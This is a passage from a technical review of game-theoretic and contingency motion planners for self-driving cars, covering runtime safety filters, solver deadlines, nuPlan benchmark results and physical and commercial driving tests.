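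Human drivers don't run the scheme, so although the planner could treat their departures from the equilibrium as disturbances, nothing would pull the drivers back to the planned trajectory. A driver whose acceleration differs from the plan by 2 m/s² for four seconds ends up 16 metres from the predicted position. A safety margin large enough to cover that error would bring back the freezing robot problem.

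Feasibility also doesn't ensure that the players settle at a resting point. Repeatedly solving a game can make players destabilise each other even if each would be stable alone. Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026), in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games*, correct this with a filter. At each step, it picks the allowed plans closest to the equilibrium that reduce a measure of distance from the resting point by a chosen factor. If the equilibrium already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged. The most any player could gain by deviating from the filtered plans shrinks towards zero over time.

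The proof covers limits on the players' controls but not on their positions, so it cannot include a minimum distance between cars. It also requires linear dynamics that are stable without control, and a car doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't return to its lane by itself after being pushed sideways. The result is useful for systems of cooperating controllers, but it does not guarantee that cars will avoid collisions.

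### A planner that proposes and a filter that overrides

Because these proofs require strong assumptions about the other players' behavior, many designs handle safety in a separate layer. The game planner computes a control, and a *runtime filter* checks it just before the car carries it out.

One type of filter uses a control barrier function to make the smallest change to a command that keeps the car safe. Suppose the safety margin is the distance to an obstacle minus the car's stopping distance, and the filter lets this margin shrink by at most 20% per step. If the margin is 10 metres, the next state must leave at least 8. The filter accepts a command that would leave 9 metres, but replaces one that would leave only 5 with the nearest command that leaves 8. Planners can also use control barrier functions to select the players in the game.

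Another type switches to a prepared manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, when the margin gets too small. After a serious fault, a supervisor may end the journey by bringing the car to a *minimal risk condition*, such as being parked on the hard shoulder.

In Zheng and colleagues' terms, these filters are reactive and contingency plans are proactive. The review compares them as follows:

| | Reactive filters and fallbacks | Proactive branching plans |
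|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, if the model is right | the car stays in a safe set or reaches a safe stop | no violation on the modelled branches before the horizon |
| Caution | often high, because many assume the worst case | usually lower, but higher if the branches must cover many cases |
| Computation | mostly before driving, with a quick check on the road | mostly on the road |
| What limits the size of the problem | number of quantities in the state | number of scenarios |

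Besides delaying the car, a cautious filter may switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which makes the ride rough. If it assumes the worst case for every possible interaction, the car may freeze. If it detects a hazard too late, the car will already be in a state where no control can avoid a collision. A proactive planner can steer away from such states beforehand.

The quick check on the road depends on a large calculation done in advance. Exact methods for finding the largest safe set become impractical at about five state variables unless engineers simplify the problem, and two cars with four variables each already have eight. Engineers can instead write a barrier function by hand, but a badly chosen one may leave the filter with no allowed control during an aggressive cut-in. Building the filter around a known backup manoeuvre avoids this under the stated assumptions,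 but makes the safe region smaller.

Zheng and colleagues expect future systems to combine a branching planner, which makes slower strategic decisions, with a filter that makes fast checks. The fallback still depends on assumptions about how other people behave. If someone doesn't behave as modelled, for example by breaking traffic rules, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision, according to the review. Emergency braking, for instance, could cause a rear-end collision if the driver behind is following too closely.

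### Filters that use what the car has learned

A safety filter, like a planner, can be more or less conservative depending on how closely a person follows the game model. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), the filter guards against a wider range of movements the further the person departs from the model, up to everything they could physically do.

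*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a filter that also accounts for what the car will learn next. In the simulation, a person crosses the road in front of the car, which doesn't know whether they are walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine points they are heading for. The filter guards against the movements that fit any sufficiently probable hypothesis and ignores the rest. The simulated person is trained to cause failures, and learns to move in ways that keep the car's belief close to even odds.

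In 1,000 trials with a filter that accounted for learning, the car avoided both the person and the road edge 94.3% of the time and completed its task within ten seconds 99.8% of the time. With a filter that ignored learning and assumed the worst, the rates were 77.7% and 37.6%, so the worst-case assumption did not make the car safer in practice. Both filters were neural-network approximations, so neither had the guarantee that an exact calculation would provide.

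Hu then estimated how reliable the learning filter was. In 20,000 further runs that started inside its supposed safe set, the filter failed 438 times. The car's inference about the person went wrong in 475 runs, and 71% of those ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Hu trained a classifier to reject starting situations in which the inference was likely to go wrong, and it rejected about 5% of starting situations. In 20,000 runs from the remaining situations, the filter failed 107 times, and the inference was wrong in 101 of those failures.

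With 99.999% confidence, this puts the probability of failure below 0.79%, or about one encounter in 127. The bound applies to this simulated adversary and mix of starting situations, not to every pedestrian. It also assumes that the filter's interventions do not change how the interactions tend to unfold. For a rejected situation, Hu suggests handing control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. A driverless car can only use the more cautious filter.

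### Logical rules above, contingency games below

Besides avoiding collisions, a car must obey rules and eventually reach its destination. *Context-triggered contingency games* handles these requirements in two layers.

The upper layer uses rules written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time, such as "never enter this area while another robot is in it" or "after a request, eventually go there". Before the vehicle sets off, a computer turns the rules into a game on a graph, where each node is a situation and each link is a move. It then works out which moves the vehicle must never make, which it must eventually stop making, and which it must make to progress.

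The lower layer is a contingency game that changes with the situation. The graph supplies hypotheses about what others may do next, a goal for the ego vehicle, and areas to avoid. The planner uses barrier functions to keep the vehicle out of these areas and solves the game again at every step.

The logical guarantee covers the moves on the graph. The vehicle satisfies the rules if it carries out these moves as the upper layer prescribes and the other players make only moves that the graph includes. The lower layer weakens the developers' claim that the whole system ensures both safety and progress, because its solver penalises violations of the limits instead of forbidding them. The planner also activates a restriction only when its belief in the relevant situation exceeds a threshold, so an improbable hazard may not restrict the vehicle.

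In the hardware test, a small TurtleBot had to enter an area without sharing it with a second robot. Its planner ran 20 times a second. Without the contingency game, the TurtleBot drove in and broke the rule when the other robot arrived. With the game, it anticipated the other robot's move, waited nearby and entered sooner after the area became free.

In a simulated test on a three-lane highway with three cars, the ego vehicle was trying to overtake a slow car while a fast one was moving into the middle lane. A conventional controller with a short horizon pulled out in front of the fast car and forced it to brake. The contingency game held the ego vehicle back until the fast car had passed, even with a horizon of only ten steps. The other drivers all obeyed the traffic rules, and these single demonstrations are too few to estimate a failure rate.

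### When the solver fails or is late

All of these designs need an answer within a fraction of a second. Rabbani and colleagues' race and the multi-branch tests showed that a solver may find no plan or return one that violates the safety distance. A separate program therefore has to check that a plan has arrived and that it meets the limits.

A solver may also miss its deadline. Zhang and colleagues' detailed merge planner took at most 7.2 milliseconds, well within its 100-millisecond cycle. But in the benchmark for context-triggered games, one of the older solvers averaged 0.98 seconds (standard deviation 1.14 seconds) for a 30-step merge plan, compared with 0.04 seconds for the new solver. Engle and colleagues' search is provably correct but usually too slow for replanning.

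At the queue, a small delay can cause a crash. Suppose the car plans to hold its speed for a third of a second and then brake fully. If the next plan is 0.2 seconds late and the car repeats its last command in the meantime, it starts braking 4 metres too late and hits the queue at about 7 metres per second. If it keeps following the old plan, it brakes on time and stops. A terminal safe set therefore also protects against a late solver, provided that the car stores the whole plan and not only its first step.

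Zheng and colleagues describe a system that uses the same principle while a slow language model works out how to respond to an unfamiliar scene. A branching planner keeps fallback trajectories available until the model finishes. More generally, they advise that monitors intervene early enough to allow for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

An old plan is a safe fallback only if it doesn't rely on anyone else's cooperation. If the ego vehicle merged expecting the driver behind to brake, continuing with the same plan still depends on the driver braking. The stored fallback has to be safe for everything the driver might do within the stated limits, and the planner has to check this before the ego vehicle leaves the ramp.

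## How well do these planners perform in simulation and on real roads?

In most of the simulations described so far, the planner's developers also chose the traffic, and the other drivers often solved the same kind of game as the ego vehicle. Shared benchmarks built from recorded driving are a harder test because nobody designed their traffic to suit a particular planner.

### What the benchmarks measure

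nuPlan is a driving simulator with about 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. The planner takes the place of the human driver who made the recording and drives for 15 seconds, with ten updates a second. This is a *closed-loop simulation*, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, explain the scoring. The planner earns points for progress, comfort and keeping enough time to avoid a collision, but it gets zero for a scene if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The final score is the average over all scenes, from 0 to 100.

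Researchers usually report results on one or more of three sets of scenes:

- Val14 has about 1,100 scenes of 14 types, most of them easy.
- Test14-hard has the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100 candidates, on which a strong rule-based planner scored lowest.
- interPlan consists of nuPlan scenes that researchers edited to make them rarer and more interactive.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) lists jaywalkers, accident sites, construction zones and lane changes at different traffic densities among interPlan's challenges. Many papers use a version with 80 scenes, while *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses the full set of 335. The paper that introduced interPlan, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), acknowledges that designing scenes by hand or with simple rules limits their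 number.

The simulator can either replay the other cars' recorded movements, so they ignore the ego vehicle, or control the cars with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules for following the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react in either mode because nuPlan's developers considered their behaviour too hard to model, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

IDM cars are poorly suited to testing game-theoretic planners because they respond only to the car ahead in their own lane. They do not react to an ego vehicle that edges towards them from the next lane, and they brake too hard if it moves in. Hagedorn and colleagues therefore replaced them with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, which lets cars react to vehicles in other lanes. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with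 9.60 metres for IDM cars.

### Better forecasts or more options?

A simple planner called PDM-Closed does very well on Val14. It considers 15 candidate trajectories, combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane, and predicts that all other road users will keep a constant velocity. It then simulates each candidate and picks the one that scores best under a formula close to the benchmark's own scoring rule.

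*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* tests how much this planner would gain from knowing the future. These are its Val14 scores in replayed traffic:

| Forecast of other road users | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.07 |
| Constant velocity | 92.84 |
| Perfect | 93.80 |

The planner clearly needs a forecast, but it scores only about one point higher with a perfect forecast than with a crude one. Constant velocity is a good approximation over a tenth of a second, after which the planner gets new observations. The planner was also already close to the maximum score on these mostly easy scenes.

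However, this result does not show how useful it is to predict people's reactions to the ego vehicle, because nobody in replayed traffic reacts. The researchers could not run the same test in reactive traffic because the other cars' motion would depend on the ego vehicle's plan, and PDM-Closed needs the forecast before it chooses a plan. Game-theoretic planners are designed to handle this circularity.

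Three other planners that link prediction and planning more closely scored lower on interPlan when given the true reactions of IDM cars than when using their own predictions. DTPP, which searches a tree of possible trajectories, fell from 37.27 to 25.12, even though it had fewer collisions. Perhaps the learned parts of these planners had adapted to imperfect forecasts during training. The experiment shows that these planners use forecasts badly, but it doesn't show that good forecasts are useless.

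Giving the planner more varied candidate plans made a much larger difference. PDM-Closed's candidates all follow its lane, so it never chooses a lane change, however accurate its forecasts are. The researchers added candidates that move into other lanes along the route to create SPDM. With 60 candidates, SPDM scored 63.66 on interPlan, compared with 41.88 for PDM-Closed. Increasing PDM-Closed's own candidates to 60 raised its score only to 42.96, so the improvement came from the variety of candidates rather than their number. On the easier Val14 scenes, the added candidates slightly lowered the score, from 92.84 to 91.49 in replayed traffic.

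### Adding a game to a learned predictor

*Driving is a Game*, by Distelzweig and colleagues, presents BIBeR, a planner that starts from SPDM's candidate trajectories and adds iterated best response. It uses 128 candidates for the ego vehicle and, for each nearby road user, five possible trajectories from a neural network, all four seconds long. The planner keeps these trajectories fixed and repeatedly reweights them based on how well each fits with the other road users' trajectories.

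At each update, BIBeR multiplies a trajectory's weight by exp(*c* × *R*), where *R* is its reward and *c* is the planner's confidence in its model of that road user. Suppose the ego vehicle intends to merge, and the network gives the driver behind a 70% chance of holding speed and a 30% chance of slowing down. If holding speed would cause a collision, with a reward of −1.5, and slowing down has a reward of zero, full confidence (*c* = 1) raises the probability of slowing down to 66% after one update and 90% after two. With a confidence of 0.2, the first update raises it only to 37%.

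BIBeR uses Bayes' rule to calculate the confidence, comparing each driver's actual motion with both the network's original forecast and the one adjusted by the game. If the driver has followed the original forecast more closely, confidence falls and BIBeR behaves more like a planner that predicts first and plans second. Turning this mechanism on improved the time-to-collision part of the score, especially in lane changes, but didn't consistently affect the other parts.

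BIBeR models a limited kind of game because it calculates rewards for progress and comfort only for the ego vehicle and rewards other drivers only for keeping their distance. The other drivers' reluctance to slow down is reflected only in the network's initial probabilities, which repeated updates can outweigh.

The order of updates also affects performance. The ego vehicle normally updates first and the others adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues made it update last, it adapted more to the others and its performance dropped significantly. In a merge with two equilibria, updating first can favour the equilibrium in which the other driver makes room. BIBeR also stops after a fixed number of updates, so its result only approximates an equilibrium.

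The main test used interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes. Comparing BIBeR with its simpler relatives separates the benefit of the game from the benefit of having more candidates:

| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, stays in its lane | 61.55 | 54.06 |
| SPDM, can also change lanes | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR, adds the game | 81.17 | 70.03 |
| BIBeR with a constant-velocity filter | 84.53 | 66.04 |

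The reported 11% improvement is the 6.6 points that the game added in SMART traffic, raising the score from 63.40 to 70.03. The additional candidates had already added 9.3 points. In IDM traffic, the candidates added 22.5 points, but the game on its own lowered the score by 2.9. This drop is unsurprising, because BIBeR assumes that other drivers will respond to a lane change and IDM cars do not. The filter, which first removes candidates that would be unsafe if everyone kept a constant velocity, made up for the loss but left BIBeR only half a point ahead of SPDM.

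Thirty scenes are also too few to measure the gain precisely. In SMART traffic, BIBeR avoided collisions in 29 of the 30 scenes and SPDM in 28. The difference was larger for time to collision: BIBeR kept enough of it in 26 scenes and SPDM in 20. BIBeR made slightly less progress and met the comfort standard in 22 scenes, compared with 28 for SPDM. So BIBeR scored higher mainly because it kept larger safety margins.

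The game did not help in scenes with less interaction. On Val14 with SMART traffic, BIBeR scored 87.36 and SPDM scored 88.53. On a random sample of nuPlan scenes, BIBeR scored 86.50 and SPDM scored 89.50. BIBeR was slightly ahead on Test14-hard, with 75.72 to SPDM's 75.01.

Distelzweig and colleagues also replaced BIBeR's predictor, which forecasts each road user separately, with one that forecasts all road users jointly. The interPlan score in IDM traffic fell from 55.59 to 49.37. They attribute the drop to the fact that a joint forecast already determines who will give way, which leaves the game fewer options. But the two networks differ in other respects, so the comparison does not establish that this caused the drop.

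BIBeR is too slow to update ten times a second as scheduled, which would allow 100 milliseconds per update. It took 257 milliseconds with ten rounds of best response and 172 with none. Most of the improvement in score came from the first round. On the random sample with IDM traffic, BIBeR scored 61.88 with no rounds, 89.89 with one and 90.92 with ten. The gain from the first round overstates the value of interaction, because with no rounds BIBeR does not rank the ego vehicle's candidates for progress or comfort. Distelzweig and colleagues expect that a version in a faster programming language could run in real time.

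### When the traffic changes, so do the rankings

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners and baselines in both IDM and SMART traffic, and nearly all scored lower with SMART. One was GameFormer, a neural network that predicts everyone's motion in several rounds, each responding to the last. Its score fell from 82 to 78 on Val14 and from 70 to 62 on Test14-hard, so its game-theoretic design didn't prevent a drop when other drivers behaved differently.

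The best planner on both sets, CaRL, uses reinforcement learning rather than solving a game. It learns by driving in simulation and adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. *CaRL* (2025) reports training it on 500 million samples from nuPlan. In SMART traffic, the planner scored 90 on Val14 and 82 on Test14-hard, ahead of BIBeR's 87 and 76 in the later paper.

But CaRL did much worse in dense lane changes. Hagedorn and colleagues report results for ten interPlan scenes at each of three traffic densities, again with SMART traffic:

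| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| GameFormer | 30 | 47 | 37 |
| DTPP | 58 | 56 | 24 |
| CaRL | 69 | 49 | 29 |

CaRL averaged 49 over the three densities, while BIBeR scored 70 on the same 30 scenes. This is the best benchmark evidence for adding a game to a planner, although CaRL was trained in IDM traffic and the high-density scenes were very different from its training scenes. In high density, CaRL scored 66 with IDM cars and 29 with SMART cars. PDM-Closed did better than CaRL in dense traffic partly because staying in its lane is reasonable when no safe gap exists.

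A different traffic model can reverse the rankings. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced IDM with another neural network, which generates cars' motion by gradually removing noise from random trajectories. Only the cars likely to interact most with the ego vehicle react, and the rest follow the recording. This table compares the effects of the two learned traffic models on Test14-hard, with scores rounded to whole numbers:

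| Planner | IDM to SMART | IDM to nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 to 74 | 75 to 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 to 63 | 69 to 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 to 58 | 60 to 73 |
| Replay of the human driver | 69 to 64 | 69 to 86 |

Diffusion Planner and PlanTF, which learn by imitating human drivers, perform worse than the rule-based PDM-Closed with SMART traffic but better than it with nuPlan-R traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark reveals learned planners' advantage in complex interactions.

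The last row, a replay of the human driver, suggests another explanation. A replay can't react to anything, so it does well only if the surrounding traffic stays close to the original recording. Its much higher score under nuPlan-R suggests that traffic there stays closer to the recording than SMART's does, partly because many of the cars are replays too. Planners that imitate people would also benefit, since they tend to stay close to what the original driver did. Both traffic models are more realistic than IDM by their developers' measures, but those measures don't show which one ranks planners correctly.

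nuPlan-R did not test a game-theoretic planner. None of the planners in either comparison was a contingency game, so the benefits of branching that Peters and colleagues found in their own simulations have yet to face these benchmarks. In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues call for standard benchmarks to help close the gap between theoretical guarantees and practical testing.

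### Tests with physical vehicles

Physical tests add delays, imperfect control and real vehicle dynamics. Most have used small robots or model cars, as in the four-car miniature race, and few have included people who could drive as they liked.

In the best-known full-size test of a game-theoretic planner, a car raced against a simulated opponent. *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the planner, which uses iterated best response with an extra term that estimates how much the opponent will yield to avoid a collision. Blocking, faking and opportunistic overtaking emerged from the game without being learned from examples. The planner significantly outperformed a model predictive controller that ignored interaction, both in simulation and in races between two scale cars.

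This test shows that the planner can control a real car while solving a game. It is less informative about ordinary traffic, because a track has no pedestrians or oncoming cars, and racing drivers want to get ahead of each other, which makes blocking a good tactic even though it is bad behaviour on a public road.

Panahandeh and colleagues' test on the WATonoBus shuttle bus came closer to everyday driving. Researchers have also used game-theoretic planners to drive full-size experimental cars through intersections, including one test at an unsignalised intersection in real traffic. These tests show that the software works outside a simulator, but a handful of successful manoeuvres is too few to establish a collision rate.

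*GamePlan* (2021) involved more people. Three recruited participants drove real cars in a scene where vehicles merged onto a road from a driveway. Each had a destination and a set of permitted actions, and nobody told them that the others were taking part. The researchers calculated a measure of each person's driving style from their trajectories and used it to apply their method. Because people drove all three cars, the demonstration did not test whether an autonomous vehicle could carry out the plan, or how people would respond to one.

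Connected vehicles make the problem easier because they can coordinate directly. Fang's *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* describes a potential game for connected autonomous vehicles that share the road with human drivers. The planner continually updates its estimate of each human driver's preferences by comparing the driver's behaviour with the game's predictions. This updating improved the rate of successful cooperation in ablation tests, which were followed by field tests.

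The small robots in the tests by Huang and colleagues and by Peters moved at less than 1 metre per second. The full-size cars that used contingency plans on ice and past parked cars drove faster, but their planners did not solve a game and no other driver was moving. The interactions these planners can handle in simulation therefore go well beyond those that researchers have tested with people at normal road speeds.

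### Driverless fleets

Commercial driverless cars interact with people in traffic every day, but their operators publish little about how the planners work. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, the largest American operator, describes a learned model that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the car, along with a separate check on those trajectories. Waymo does not describe an equilibrium solver, but it may have left one out because the paper is a general overview.

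*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's driving with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, than estimated for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo employees wrote the study, and its human benchmarks depend on corrections for unreported crashes.

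Even if these figures are right, they cannot be credited to one planning method, because the study compares Waymo's whole system with human drivers, not with the same cars running a different planner. The cars also have sensors on every side, detailed maps, remote staff who can advise them, and software that doesn't get tired or drunk, and Waymo chooses where they operate. Crash rates don't measure hesitation, so a car that waited too long at every merge could still have a low crash rate.

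A lot can depend on a decision made before another road user is visible. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

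Waymo also said the child emerged from behind a tall SUV. The company said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It cited a model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

That comparison supports the claim that the car reacted quickly, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been travelling at 17 miles per hour. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. A slightly lower speed could have mattered, because braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 miles per hour would stop a car travelling at about 16 in the same distance.

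The car could not have included this child as a player in its game because the child was hidden, like the child behind the van in the earlier example. An occlusion-aware planner might have slowed down beforehand, by an amount that depended on how fast it assumed a hidden child could run.
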